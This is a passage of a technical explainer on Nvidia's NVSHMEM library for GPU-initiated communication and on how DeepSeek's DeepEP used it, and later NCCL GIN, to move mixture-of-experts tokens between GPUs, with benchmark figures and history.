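# NVSHMEM, Nvidia's library for GPU-initiated communication, and its use in DeepSeek's DeepEP

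## From Cray's SHMEM to NVSHMEM: how one GPU writes into another's memory

NVSHMEM is an Nvidia library that lets a program running on one graphics processor (GPU) read and write the memory of another, in the same server or a different one. It is Nvidia's implementation of OpenSHMEM for clusters of its own GPUs. OpenSHMEM is a programming model that goes back to the supercomputers of the early 1990s. NVSHMEM's early users worked mainly in scientific computing. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepEP, an open-source library that used NVSHMEM to move data between the parts of its language models.

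### Traffic that nobody can schedule in advance

A large language model is too big for one GPU, so its operators spread it over many GPUs, which constantly have to exchange intermediate results. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, joins GPUs that are close together, mostly within one server. Between servers, the data passes through network cards and, in many Nvidia clusters, over a high-speed network called InfiniBand. These cards support remote direct memory access (RDMA), so they can move data between the memories of two machines without the machines' main processors (CPUs) copying it. On recent hardware, NVLink can carry about 900 gigabytes a second out of each GPU, while one InfiniBand card can carry about 50.

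A GPU contains many processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM runs many threads at once, in groups of 32 called warps, and several warps make up a thread block. A program that runs on the GPU is called a kernel, and the CPU normally launches it. While an SM is busy moving data, it isn't available for computation, so communication reduces the GPU's computing capacity even when the links have spare bandwidth.

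Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models create awkward traffic between GPUs. A small router inside the model picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Expert parallelism (EP) places different experts on different GPUs; "EP 64" means they are spread over 64. Each MoE layer then needs two exchanges. Dispatch sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts, and combine returns the results to the GPU the token came from and sums them. The sizes of these transfers depend on the text and change from layer to layer, and they become known only on the GPU, once the router has run. The individual messages are also small. A token in DeepSeek-V3, one of the company's models, takes up 7 kibibytes in 8-bit form, according to Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Initiated Communication*.

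Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, grew up around a different pattern. It specialises in collectives, operations that a whole group of GPUs performs together, such as AllReduce, in which every GPU contributes an array of numbers and all of them receive the sum. In NCCL's original design, as Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, describe it, the CPU queues each collective and the library selects the algorithm and the schedule. That works well when the same large exchange recurs at every step. With an MoE layer the CPU sits in the wrong place, because the information about who needs what is on the GPU, and a round trip through the CPU delays every layer. Hence the appeal of GPU-initiated communication, in which code already running on the GPU starts the transfer itself. (NCCL has since gained an interface of this kind, called GIN.)

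In the send-and-receive style of the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the most common library in scientific computing, the receiving side must post a receive that matches each send. Nvidia's documentation lists three problems when thousands of GPU threads do this: they contend for locks on shared data structures, the ordering rules force messages to go one at a time, and some messages arrive before anyone has posted the matching receive. A one-sided operation avoids these problems because the thread that starts the transfer specifies everything, including where in the other GPU's memory the data should land, and the other GPU makes no matching call.

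### A Cray library from 1993

One-sided operations are much older than GPU clusters. Cray Research introduced the SHMEM library in 1993 for its T3D supercomputer, whose hardware let any processor access another's memory without involving that other processor. Cray's own paper *Shared Memory Access (SHMEM) Routines* (Feind, 1995) shows processor 1 writing ten numbers into an array on processor 2 with a single call. The same program in PVM, a message-passing library of the time, needs a send on one processor and a receive on the other. Feind reported peak rates of about 130 megabytes a second for writes (puts) and 40 for reads (gets), and advised programmers to build their algorithms on puts. The paper also recommended using a portable message-passing library for most of a program and SHMEM for the bottleneck.

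SHMEM's weak point was portability. At first it ran only on the T3D. After Cray Research merged with Silicon Graphics in 1996, the library spread, and Quadrics, HP, IBM and others produced their own versions, but code written for one generally did not run on another. *Introducing OpenSHMEM* (Chapman, Curtis and colleagues, 2010) announced an effort to bring the variants into one open standard. Version 1.0 was finished two years later, with the US Department of Defense and Oak Ridge National Laboratory as sponsors. *OpenSHMEM Application Programming Interface* (Chapman, Curtis and colleagues, 2012) describes SHMEM's history and sets out the rules that NVSHMEM later adopted.

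*NVSHMEM*, a 2019 slide deck by Goswami, Langer and Potluri, describes Nvidia's library as an "experimental implementation of OpenSHMEM" and a "research vehicle", which users could request by e-mail. GPU code could already start transfers, but those bound for another server had to go through the CPU. Nvidia's *Scaling Scientific Computing with NVSHMEM*, from 2020, showcased a neural-network package from the Livermore laboratory and two numerical solvers. In 2022 Nvidia removed the CPU step with InfiniBand GPUDirect Async (IBGDA), the feature that matters most for MoE models running across servers. AMD and Intel have since released their own OpenSHMEM-style GPU libraries, rocSHMEM and Intel SHMEM, each tied to its maker's software and hardware.

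### The symmetric heap and the address rule

A GPU that wants to write into another's memory needs an address there. NVSHMEM makes this cheap by imposing a common layout. Every GPU in a job sets aside a region called the symmetric heap, and all of them must allocate from it together, each requesting the same amount. A given buffer therefore lies at the same distance from the start of the heap on every GPU, even though the heaps themselves may start at different addresses. Finding the remote copy takes one subtraction and one addition:

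remote address = base of the peer's heap + (local pointer − base of the local heap)

For example, suppose a server has four GPUs, each with a heap of 1,000 bytes. When the job starts, the process in charge of GPU 0 reserves one continuous range of 4,000 addresses, say from 10,000 on. GPU 0's own heap starts at 10,000, and the heaps of its three neighbours appear at 11,000, 12,000 and 13,000. If the program then allocates a buffer at 10,240 on GPU 0, the buffer's offset is 240. To write into the same buffer on the neighbour whose heap appears at 12,000, GPU 0 uses address 12,240.

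For a GPU in another server, the arithmetic is the same, but the base comes from a different table. If that GPU's heap starts at 70,000 in its own address space, the result is 70,240. GPU 0's memory system can't use this address, so GPU 0 can only pass it to a network card, along with a key that permits access to that region. Programs never handle these remote addresses. They give the library a local pointer and the target GPU's number, and the library translates them into the remote address. In the introductory example of Nvidia's *Using NVSHMEM*, each GPU in a ring writes its own number into the same variable on the next GPU. With eight GPUs, GPU 0 ends up holding a 7 and GPU 1 a 0, without any GPU calling a receive function.

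Reserving addresses does not use up memory. NVSHMEM attaches physical memory to the range only when a program's allocations require it, and each time the heap grows in this way, Ma and colleagues explain, the library goes through a fixed routine:

1. It creates the block of physical memory.
2. It maps the block into the reserved range and grants access to the GPUs that can reach it directly.
3. It registers the block for direct access between GPUs.
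4. It adds the block to the pool from which programs allocate.
5. It registers the block with the network cards, for the GPUs that cannot reach it directly.

The GPUs then exchange the handles they need, refresh their tables and wait for one another. This is slow, and the allocator simply scans a list of free blocks until it finds one that is big enough, but speed hardly matters here because programs normally allocate once, at the start. Symmetry can also waste memory in an MoE model, because a GPU whose experts receive few tokens must set aside as large a symmetric receive buffer as one whose experts receive many.

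### The fast path: an ordinary store

The next step after the address calculation depends on whether the GPU can access its peer's memory directly. The library's CPU code determines this during set-up. It usually checks whether both GPUs are in the same machine and whether Nvidia's CUDA software reports direct access between them. If both are true, it maps the peer's heap and records the base address in the table for direct access.

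From then on, to perform a put, the GPU code looks up a base address in the table, applies the rule and executes a store instruction, the same kind it uses to write to the GPU's own memory. The hardware carries the store over NVLink. For larger transfers, all the threads of a warp or a block share the copying. Neither the CPU nor a network card takes part, but the copying uses SMs that the model also needs for its arithmetic.

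NVLink, the faster path, used to connect only GPUs in the same server. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, it connects 72 GPUs across a whole rack. Nvidia's *Enhancing Application Portability and Compatibility across New Platforms* describes how NVSHMEM 3.0 uses NVLink within such a rack and RDMA between racks.

### The slow path: a CPU proxy or IBGDA

All other transfers go through a network card, which takes requests from a queue in memory. To start a transfer, either the CPU or the GPU writes a request into the queue with the source address, the destination address and the size, then "rings the doorbell" by writing to a register on the card to signal that work is waiting.

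In the older arrangement, a CPU thread acts as a proxy for the GPU. The GPU writes a description of the transfer into a buffer in the CPU's memory. The proxy thread, which constantly polls this buffer, turns the description into a request for the network card and rings the card's doorbell. The card reads the data directly from GPU memory, bypassing the CPU, and sends it. It then reports completion to the CPU, which notifies the GPU.

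With IBGDA, the queue moves into GPU memory. An SM writes the request and rings the doorbell, and the card reads the request and the data from the GPU and reports completion there, without involving the CPU. Nvidia compared the two methods in the post that introduced IBGDA, using four servers with A100 GPUs and 200-gigabit InfiniBand cards, with NVLink switched off so that all traffic used the network. With single 8-byte puts, the proxy peaked at about 1.7 million a second, however many threads were sending. IBGDA reached 180 million, not far from the card's limit of 215 million. For block transfers below 1 kibibyte, IBGDA's throughput was up to 9.5 times the proxy's. Both methods could fill the link with large enough messages, but the proxy needed at least 16 kibibytes and IBGDA only 2, and a 7-kibibyte token falls between those sizes.

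Newer measurements show that a CPU proxy can send a single small message about as fast as a GPU can. Baydamirli and colleagues wrote a minimal transport of each kind to separate the delay caused by the mechanism from the delay added by the library around it. Their GPU version completed an 8-byte write in 4.0 microseconds, and a well-tuned CPU proxy came within 0.07 microseconds of that. On a full round trip the proxy was faster, at 5.9 microseconds against 6.9. Much of the delay in practice comes from library code: issuing a write took 0.7 microseconds in the minimal GPU version and 5.3 through NVSHMEM's public interface. The GPU has an advantage when sending very many small messages at once. On the InfiniBand machines they tested, GPU submission reached 260 million messages a second and the proxy stayed well below that, although on newer GB200 hardware the proxy reached 90% of the GPU's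 rate. A proxy also ties up a CPU core, and its speed depends on the state that core is in. These results matter for the argument about dependence on Nvidia because libraries that use a CPU proxy can work with other makers' GPUs and network cards.

IBGDA is much less portable. Nvidia's user guide lists only network cards from Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020, as suitable. According to the guide, the CPU proxy is still the default and users have to switch IBGDA on. Security may be one reason it is off by default. To ring the doorbell, a GPU needs part of another device mapped into its address space, and Nvidia's driver permits that only with a special setting.

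### Five operations

Programs written for NVSHMEM have a long list of functions to choose from, but five kinds of operation carry most of the weight here:

- A put writes data into another GPU's memory.
- A get reads data from another GPU's memory.
- An atomic operation changes a value there in one indivisible step, for example by adding to a counter.
- A fence makes sure that earlier puts to a given GPU arrive before later ones to the same GPU, without waiting for any of them to finish.
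- Quiet waits until the operations that the caller has issued are complete and visible at their destinations.

Fence and quiet are necessary because NVSHMEM doesn't otherwise guarantee order. If one GPU sends a batch of tokens and then raises a counter on the receiver to signal their arrival, the counter can arrive first unless there is a fence in between, and the receiver then reads an incomplete buffer. According to Nvidia's *Memory Ordering*, a fence guarantees the order of delivery, but only quiet guarantees completion. NVSHMEM is less strict than the OpenSHMEM standard in one respect. If a program adds 1 to the same remote counter twice and reads the old value each time, OpenSHMEM guarantees that the second reading is higher. NVSHMEM doesn't, because, according to Nvidia's *Memory Model*, enforcing this guarantee would slow down every such operation on a GPU. Programmers have to insert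 a fence where the order matters.

### How close it comes to the hardware

Ma and colleagues measured how much of the links' capacity NVSHMEM can use. Five of the nine authors work at Nvidia and four at ETH Zürich, so this is largely Nvidia's own account, though one with access to people who know the code. Their newer figures come from B200 GPUs and version 3.8.0 of the library. Their older figures come from version 3.3.9 on a cluster of servers, each with eight H200 GPUs and eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards. For the bandwidth tests on that cluster, they used 32 thread blocks of 256 threads to issue the transfers and averaged eight trials.

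| | H200, version 3.3.9 | B200, version 3.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Put over NVLink | 313 of 450 GB/s | 672 of 900 GB/s |
| Put over InfiniBand, one card | 48.0 of 50 GB/s | 48.9 of 50 GB/s |
| Delay for a small message, NVLink | 1.8–2.5 microseconds | about 2.5 microseconds (512 bytes) |
| Delay for a small message, InfiniBand | about 9.5 microseconds (256 bytes) | about 20 microseconds (512 bytes) |
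| AllReduce across servers, NVSHMEM | below 0.20 GB/s | below 0.14 GB/s |
| AllReduce across servers, NCCL | 180–252 GB/s | 191–364 GB/s |

A put over InfiniBand uses nearly all of the network card's bandwidth. Over NVLink, about a quarter of the bandwidth goes unused on the B200, and somewhat more on the H200. The paper attributes the H200's shortfall to address translation, synchronisation and the division of work among threads. The two columns differ in message size and software as well as hardware, so the GPU may not be the cause of the longer InfiniBand delay on the B200.

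Reading is slower than writing, much as it was on Cray's machine, because a thread has to wait for the data it reads but can issue a write and carry on. On the H200, a bulk get over NVLink peaked at 141 gigabytes a second, less than half the figure for a put. With single values, puts reached 172 gigabytes a second and gets under 9. Small transfers waste bandwidth in either direction, and the paper recommends batching them wherever bandwidth matters.

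Across servers, NVSHMEM's AllReduce was more than a thousand times slower than NCCL's in the default configuration that the authors tested on the B200. Some of the H200 runs timed out. Within a single server, AllReduce did well when the CPU launched it, reaching 264 gigabytes a second on the H200 against 276 for NCCL's best method. The authors' explanation is that Nvidia optimised NVSHMEM's collectives for groups of GPUs joined by NVLink and did little to optimise them beyond those groups. Collectives started from inside a kernel are also limited because only one thread block can work on each. On the H200, AllReduce launched this way peaked at 30 gigabytes a second even within a server. NCCL is also an Nvidia product, so the authors' affiliations give no obvious reason to doubt this comparison.

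NVSHMEM is the wrong tool for regular exchanges of large arrays between servers. It is better suited to dispatch and combine, which consist of many separate deliveries to destinations that the GPU has only just computed. A program can build both operations from puts and atomic counters without calling any NVSHMEM collectives, and DeepEP comes very close to doing so.

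## DeepEP in 2025: moving tokens between experts on export-limited H800 chips

DeepSeek wrote DeepEP for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for Chinese customers with slower NVLink connections between chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting to China any chip that combined high computing power with a total transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. The H100 was over the limit, with 900 gigabytes a second on NVLink alone. Nvidia cut this to 400 on the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of its hardware, gives "regulatory compliance" as the reason for the cut.

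NVLink's 400 gigabytes a second is 200 in each direction, of which about 160 is usable in practice. Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster has its own InfiniBand card, which carries 50 gigabytes a second. Zhao and colleagues present the eight cards per server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's own H100 cluster has the same number, according to the hardware list in *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025). The H800 servers therefore had slower connections between their own GPUs than the H100 servers, without faster connections to other servers. DeepSeek's network design had room for 16,384 GPUs, but the company deployed just over 2,000, citing "policy and regulatory constraints".

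### Four copies of a token instead of eight

Each MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has one expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which a router picks eight for each token. During training, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and communication took about as long as computation, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The engineers responded by changing the model as well as the software, limiting each token to at most four servers. The router adds up the two highest expert scores in each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals and picks the eight experts from those.

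In DeepEP's standard test, each GPU sends 4,096 tokens of 7,168 bytes each, so one copy of them all is 29.4 megabytes. If all the experts are in other servers and each token crosses the network eight times, once per expert, the network card has to send 235 megabytes, which takes about 4.7 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes a second. Sending each token just once to each of four servers takes 2.35 milliseconds. NVLink then distributes the tokens inside each server. Even if all eight experts are on different GPUs, this takes about 1.5 milliseconds at 160 gigabytes a second, and it can happen while later tokens are still crossing the network.

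NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as the network card, so it can deliver 3.2 copies of a token in the time the card takes to receive one. DeepSeek therefore calculates that, with four servers, a token could use up to 13 experts without increasing communication time. All these times assume the network runs at full bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues consider 40 gigabytes a second more realistic, which would raise the 2.35 milliseconds to 2.9.

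Splitting the journey in this way uses computing power, because a network card can't forward data onto NVLink and SMs have to do it instead. During training, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 SMs, about 15%, for communication. The tensor cores in those SMs, their most powerful arithmetic units, sat idle. In both papers, DeepSeek asked chipmakers for separate hardware to do this work.

### The high-throughput kernels

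DeepSeek released DeepEP in February 2025. By the 25th it had 1,534 GitHub stars, according to the *DeepEP* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its high-throughput kernels are for training and for prefill, when a model reads a user's whole prompt at once. Both involve thousands of tokens per GPU, so total bandwidth matters more than the delay of any one token.

Ma and colleagues traced these kernels through the source code. A dispatch goes through five steps:

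1. **Counting.** Each GPU counts the tokens it has for every other GPU and every expert, and all the GPUs exchange these numbers. If three senders have 300, 120 and 500 tokens for a GPU, their blocks will start at positions 0, 300 and 420 of its output array. The CPU waits for the total, 920, and allocates the array.
2. **Loading.** Sender warps copy the tokens, along with their routing information, into buffers on the symmetric heap, one for each destination server.
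3. **Crossing the network.** A coordinator warp gathers several tokens into one larger put and starts it through IBGDA. The put always goes to the GPU with the same index, so GPU 3 in one server writes only to GPU 3 in the others. The coordinator then raises a counter on that GPU to announce the new tokens.
4. **Forwarding.** Forwarder warps on the receiving GPU watch the counter, read each token's routing information and copy the token over NVLink to the GPUs that hold its experts.
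5. **Unloading.** Receiver warps on those GPUs move the tokens into the output array.

Tokens cannot go straight into the output array because a network card can write only to registered memory and the array is new at every step, as *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, a technical blog post, explains. Instead, they pass through fixed-size ring buffers, which the sender fills again from the beginning when it reaches the end. One counter, the tail, records how many tokens the sender has written, and another, the head, records how many the receiver has removed. If a ring has 128 places, with the tail at 500 and the head at 400, then 100 tokens are waiting and the sender can add only 28 more before the head moves.

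Rings save memory but are hard to implement correctly. In the README for *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek warns of "potential deadlocks" and advises anyone writing their own version to consider simple buffers big enough for the worst case.

Each warp has a fixed role. SMs work in pairs called channels, and each channel handles its own slice of the tokens. Every SM in a dispatch runs 16 warps. One SM of the pair has seven senders, a coordinator and eight receivers, one for each GPU in the server. The other has eight forwarders and eight coordinators, but only one of those coordinators is active. It reports the forwarders' progress back to the sending GPUs so that they can track how much room is left in the rings. With 20 SMs, ten channels run at once, so different tokens are at different steps at any moment.

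To keep traffic between GPUs of the same index, DeepEP starts eight separate NVSHMEM groups, each containing one GPU from every server. This limits the number of connections each network card must maintain. It also means the kernels require exactly eight directly connected GPUs per server.

Combine sends results back along the same route, without the counting, since the GPUs already have a record of where every token came from. GPUs in one server first add up their results for a token over NVLink, and only the sum crosses the network. DeepSeek sends results in 16-bit format because the sums need the precision, so each copy is twice as large as in dispatch. In training, the model also passes corrections back through each layer, and DeepEP reuses its kernels for this, running combine to reverse a dispatch and dispatch to reverse a combine.

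The CPU's part in the counting step prevents the use of CUDA graphs, which are recordings of a sequence of kernels that the GPU can replay without the CPU launching each one. The wait is tolerable when there are thousands of tokens to process, but it becomes a problem when a model is generating its answer.

### The low-latency kernels

When a model writes, it produces one token per user at each step, a stage called decoding. A GPU may then have only 128 tokens to send, and there is little other work to do during the exchange of counts. DeepEP's low-latency kernels skip the exchange. Every GPU reserves a separate region for each combination of sending GPU and local expert, large enough for the most tokens that one GPU may send. A sender can then work out the destination address by itself, as *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* sets out:

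address = base + (expert × number of GPUs + sender) × region size + position in the region

Most of this memory stays empty. With 256 experts on 64 GPUs and a limit of 128 tokens per GPU, each GPU must reserve 4 × 64 × 128 = 32,768 slots, or about 235 megabytes at 7,168 bytes each. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, about 1,024 of those slots, or roughly 3%, are filled. DeepSeek recommends a limit below 256 tokens per GPU for this reason.

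To send a token, a warp converts it to 8-bit numbers, takes the next free position in the expert's region and writes the token there with a single put. Another warp handles the next of the token's eight experts. No GPU of the same index forwards the token, so a token with eight experts in other servers crosses the network eight times. Meanwhile, according to *NCCL EP* (2026), an Nvidia paper that also analyses these kernels, other warps count the tokens for each expert. After the last token for an expert has been sent, the sender publishes the count with one atomic operation.

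The count doubles as the arrival signal. The receiver waits for a nonzero value, so the sender encodes the count to be nonzero even when there are no tokens. This is safe only if the count never arrives before the tokens. NVSHMEM doesn't guarantee that by default, but a single connection between two network cards keeps its messages in order, and DeepEP sends the tokens and their count over the same connection. The receiving warps then copy the tokens out of the partly filled regions into a form that the experts can use. In the combine step, each result goes directly to a reserved place on the token's home GPU, which computes the weighted sum once all eight results have arrived.

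A framework that uses DeepEP can also separate sending from receiving by requesting a "receive hook". The dispatch call then returns a function as soon as the GPU has issued the puts. The network cards move the data in the background, and no SM has to wait for it, though SMs still have to pack the tokens beforehand and unpack them afterwards. The framework usually splits its batch in two, computes on one half while the other is in transit, and calls the function when it needs the tokens.

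### Where NVSHMEM comes in

DeepEP uses a small part of NVSHMEM, and almost all of it concerns traffic between servers. The first two functions in this table account for nearly all the calls on the critical path:

| Job | Code that does it |
|---|---|
| Sending tokens to another server | NVSHMEM's `nvshmemi_ibgda_put_nbi_warp` |
| Updating ring-buffer counters on another server | NVSHMEM's `nvshmemi_ibgda_amo_nonfetch_add` |
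| Publishing a low-latency token count on another server | an atomic operation through IBGDA |
| Start-up, symmetric heap, exchange of counts between servers, barriers | NVSHMEM |
| Ring buffers, channels and warp roles | DeepEP |
| Copying over NVLink, summing results | DeepEP |

The only NVSHMEM collective that Hamidouche and colleagues list among DeepEP's building blocks is a barrier, which makes all the GPUs in a group wait for one another. According to the installation instructions, DeepEP can be installed without NVSHMEM, but it then loses the low-latency kernels and everything that works across servers. It keeps the high-throughput kernels for a single server.

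DeepEP made few calls to NVSHMEM, but they were hard to replace for anyone who wanted to run it on another network, because they relied on the internals of Nvidia's software and network cards. The table includes names with the prefix "nvshmemi", which NVSHMEM's source code uses for internal functions that Nvidia doesn't offer as part of the public interface. DeepSeek's code also included its own file of IBGDA routines and a patch that modified NVSHMEM itself. Hamidouche and colleagues describe the result as a custom layer "tightly coupled with IBGDA", so NVSHMEM's CPU proxy couldn't take IBGDA's place. DeepSeek probably built this layer for speed, since NVSHMEM's public interface is slow to issue writes.

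### What the speed figures measure

DeepSeek's README gives results for H800s, with 4,096 tokens per GPU in the high-throughput tests and 128 in the low-latency ones. These are the figures from mid-2025:

| GPUs (EP) | High-throughput dispatch | High-throughput combine | Low-latency dispatch | Low-latency combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 153 GB/s | 158 GB/s | 77 µs | 114 µs |
| 16 | 43 GB/s | 43 GB/s | 118 µs | 195 µs |
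| 32 | 58 GB/s | 57 GB/s | 155 µs | 273 µs |
| 64 | 51 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 173 µs | 314 µs |
| 128 | – | – | 192 µs | 369 µs |
| 256 | – | – | 194 µs | 360 µs |

DeepEP's kernels improved after their first release. In April 2025, engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent contributed changes that made the high-throughput kernels up to 30% faster. In June, the low-latency kernels began to use NVLink wherever possible, although the README still listed them under the heading "pure RDMA".

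Within a server, the high-throughput kernels use nearly all of the 160 gigabytes a second that NVLink can deliver. Between servers, some results exceed the 50 gigabytes a second that a network card can carry, because DeepSeek reports logical bandwidth, which is all the data the kernels deliver, including data that never leaves its server, divided by the time taken. This is clearest in the low-latency results, where the README lists an "RDMA bandwidth" of 98 gigabytes a second for dispatch at EP 8, even though all eight GPUs are in one server. Over 77 microseconds, that comes to about 7.5 megabytes, the size of all 1,024 messages that one GPU sends. At EP 256, the listed bandwidth of 39 gigabytes a second over 194 microseconds comes to about the same amount, because the calculation includes every message whether or not it leaves the server.

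On a single H100 server, Hamidouche and colleagues measured 41 microseconds for a low-latency dispatch with NVLink and 161 with NVLink switched off. Switching it off also cut bandwidth from 182 to 47 gigabytes a second, and a network card can achieve only the lower figure.

The same correction applies to the high-throughput kernels. If the test spreads tokens evenly over the servers, one copy in four stays on its original server at EP 32, and one in eight at EP 64. Each network card would then have carried about 43 to 45 gigabytes a second, close to the practical limit.

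EP 16 is the exception, because half the copies stay within their own server and the network card would have carried little more than 20. NVLink was probably the bottleneck. With only two servers, each token goes to about four experts per server, more than the 3.2 that NVLink can serve while a card brings in one copy. Results from H100s, which have the full NVLink, support this. Running DeepEP on NVSHMEM, Hamidouche and colleagues measured about 85 gigabytes a second for dispatch at EP 16, twice DeepSeek's figure, but only 53 to 54 at EP 64, against DeepSeek's 51. The comparison is loose, since their EP 16 result is for 16-bit data and the software versions may differ. Still, it suggests that the export limit on NVLink halved DeepEP's speed on two servers and reduced it very little on eight, the number over which DeepSeek spread its experts in training.

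Network bandwidth limits decoding speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated the best case for a system with 50-gigabyte-per-second network cards, with each GPU handling 32 tokens at a time. Dispatch and combine would take 121 microseconds per layer. With two half-batches alternating over 61 layers, each token would take 14.8 milliseconds, so each user would get at most 67 tokens a second. If NVLink connected all the GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the same calculation would give about 1,200. DeepSeek tested neither figure, but no communication library could make up a difference that large.

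### A load instruction used against its rules

Some of DeepEP's speed comes from a trick in PTX, the low-level instruction language of Nvidia's CUDA platform. Receiving warps constantly read memory that another GPU or a network card is writing to. They would normally use a "volatile" load, which fetches the current value every time, but these loads are slow, and Nvidia's compiler doesn't automatically combine them. PTX also has a faster load for data that doesn't change while a kernel is running. This load goes through a cache that the hardware doesn't keep up to date, so using it on changing data is undefined behaviour, meaning Nvidia doesn't guarantee the result.

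DeepSeek's engineers tried it anyway. It was much faster, even compared with volatile loads they had bundled by hand, but it sometimes returned old data. When they added an option that stops the GPU from keeping a copy in its first-level cache (L1), the errors disappeared in their tests on Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100 and H800. In the README, they guess that this works because Hopper uses the same hardware for L1 and the cache for unchanging data, so if L1 keeps no copy, there is no outdated copy to read.

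That may not hold on a different chip. A kernel could then read an old counter or part of an old token without any error message, and the model would keep computing with wrong numbers. DeepSeek provided a setting that turns the trick off and recommended it to users whose kernels failed on other platforms. It also planned to remove such instructions completely.

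## 2025 to 2026: DeepEP leaves NVSHMEM and spreads to other networks and chips

The first DeepEP depended on Nvidia in four ways:

- Licence: DeepSeek published the code under the permissive MIT licence, except for the parts that referenced NVSHMEM, which fell under Nvidia's own licence.
- Programming interface: the kernels called NVSHMEM functions, including internal ones.
- GPU instructions: the kernels contained PTX, which is specific to Nvidia's GPUs.
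- Network cards: IBGDA needs cards that accept orders from a GPU, which in practice meant Nvidia's.

By late 2026 NVSHMEM's licence was no longer an obstacle, and DeepSeek had replaced NVSHMEM's interface with another from Nvidia. DeepEP's second version still used Nvidia's GPU instructions, and DeepSeek had fully tested it only on InfiniBand. Other groups had found ways to do without Nvidia's instructions and without InfiniBand.

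### The licence

Nvidia's terms covered a small part of DeepEP, but that part included the IBGDA routines and the patch to NVSHMEM. DeepSeek was already patching NVSHMEM in February 2025, so developers must have been able to get at least some of its source code by then. The source was on GitHub by December 2025, when Mao, Zhang and colleagues consulted files there that they cite in *UEP* (2026), a paper on making DeepEP portable. Nvidia's repository lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the code. DeepSeek's current README for *DeepEP* puts the whole repository under the MIT licence and makes no exception for NVSHMEM. Anyone may now adapt either library to another maker's chips, though the licences don't make the technical work easier.

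### From NVSHMEM to NCCL

Developers had reason to want NVSHMEM gone, since their training and serving software already used NCCL for its regular exchanges and DeepEP added a second communication library with its own start-up and memory management. In November 2025, Hamidouche and colleagues at Nvidia presented GIN, the part of NCCL that lets a kernel start network transfers, and tested it by running DeepEP on it.

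GIN offers one-sided puts, as NVSHMEM does, but it handles addresses and arrival signals differently. An NVSHMEM program passes a pointer into the symmetric heap. With GIN, the GPUs jointly register a buffer, called a window, and each put specifies a window and an offset within it. The buffer can be memory the program has already allocated. Nvidia designed windows to allow different sizes on different GPUs, which would waste less memory than the symmetric heap, but NCCL 2.28 still required equal sizes.

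The sender announces data by raising a numbered signal on the receiving GPU. GIN guarantees that the signal becomes visible only after all earlier puts to that GPU through the same context (a set of network connections), so the program needs no separate fence.

DeepEP's high-throughput kernels need 24 connections, but each NCCL communicator (the object that represents a group of GPUs) had only four contexts, so the port creates six communicators and spreads the connections over them. Dividing a connection's number by four gives its communicator, and the remainder gives its context, so connection 13 uses context 1 of communicator 3. Two signals per channel replace the head and tail counters of the ring buffers. In the low-latency kernels, each expert has its own signal, and the sender delivers its token count by adding it to that signal with an empty put.

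Hamidouche and colleagues compared the two libraries on H100s, using version 1.2.1 of DeepEP:

| Test | DeepEP on NVSHMEM | DeepEP on GIN |
|---|---|---|
| High-throughput dispatch, 16 GPUs, 16-bit data | 84.97 GB/s | 84.36 GB/s |
| Low-latency dispatch, 8 GPUs | 41.4 µs | 40.6 µs |
| Low-latency dispatch, 16 GPUs | 157.0 µs | 142.5 µs |
| Low-latency dispatch, 8 GPUs, NVLink off | 160.7 µs | 160.8 µs |

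Most of the other results were also within 1 to 2% of each other. GIN's lead was much larger in a bare test between two GPUs, where a small message's round trip took 16.7 microseconds, compared with 24.3 for NVSHMEM's IBGDA. DeepEP probably gained little from this because DeepSeek's custom layer already bypassed the slow parts of NVSHMEM.

In spring 2026 DeepSeek released DeepEP V2, which uses GIN by default and keeps NVSHMEM only for "legacy methods". According to the README, GIN is more lightweight and can reuse a program's existing NCCL communicators. DeepSeek also thanks Nvidia's NCCL team in the README for their support.

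DeepSeek had thus replaced one Nvidia library with another. Both libraries can use the same Nvidia software layer, DOCA GPUNetIO. GIN uses it in direct mode, in which the GPU sends commands to the network card. This mode requires an Nvidia card, ConnectX-6 Dx or newer. Nvidia's release notes for NVSHMEM 3.7.0 list DOCA GPUNetIO as a new option.

GIN can use other network cards in its second mode, where a CPU proxy passes the GPU's requests to any card that supports RDMA from GPU memory. Both modes require an Nvidia GPU. In the two-GPU test, the proxy mode took 18.0 microseconds, 1.3 more than the direct mode. However, Hamidouche and colleagues published no separate DeepEP results for the proxy mode, and DeepSeek calls V2 "fully tested" only on InfiniBand.

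### Too many SMs, and V2's answer

DeepEP still used 24 SMs per GPU in the GIN tests, so changing the library did not free any for the model's computation.

Li, Liu and colleagues made this a central criticism of DeepEP in *SwiftEP*, presented at the networking conference NSDI in May 2026. Most of them work at Tencent, which had contributed to DeepEP. They examined prefill on the H20, a later Nvidia chip that has 78 SMs and was made for the Chinese market. DeepEP occupied 24 of the SMs, so the model could use only 54, or 69%, while communication was running. About 71% of the warps on those 24 SMs were copying data between buffers.

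The paper also reports that DeepEP left much of the available bandwidth idle. To find the bottleneck, the researchers replaced the NVLink transfers with a pause as long as a perfect transfer would take. The measured bandwidth rose almost to the theoretical maximum, so the bottleneck was in the NVLink transfers, not the network. DeepEP moved data over NVLink by loading it into an SM's registers and storing it on the other GPU. On the H20, this method reached only about half of NVLink's peak bandwidth, even with every register in use.

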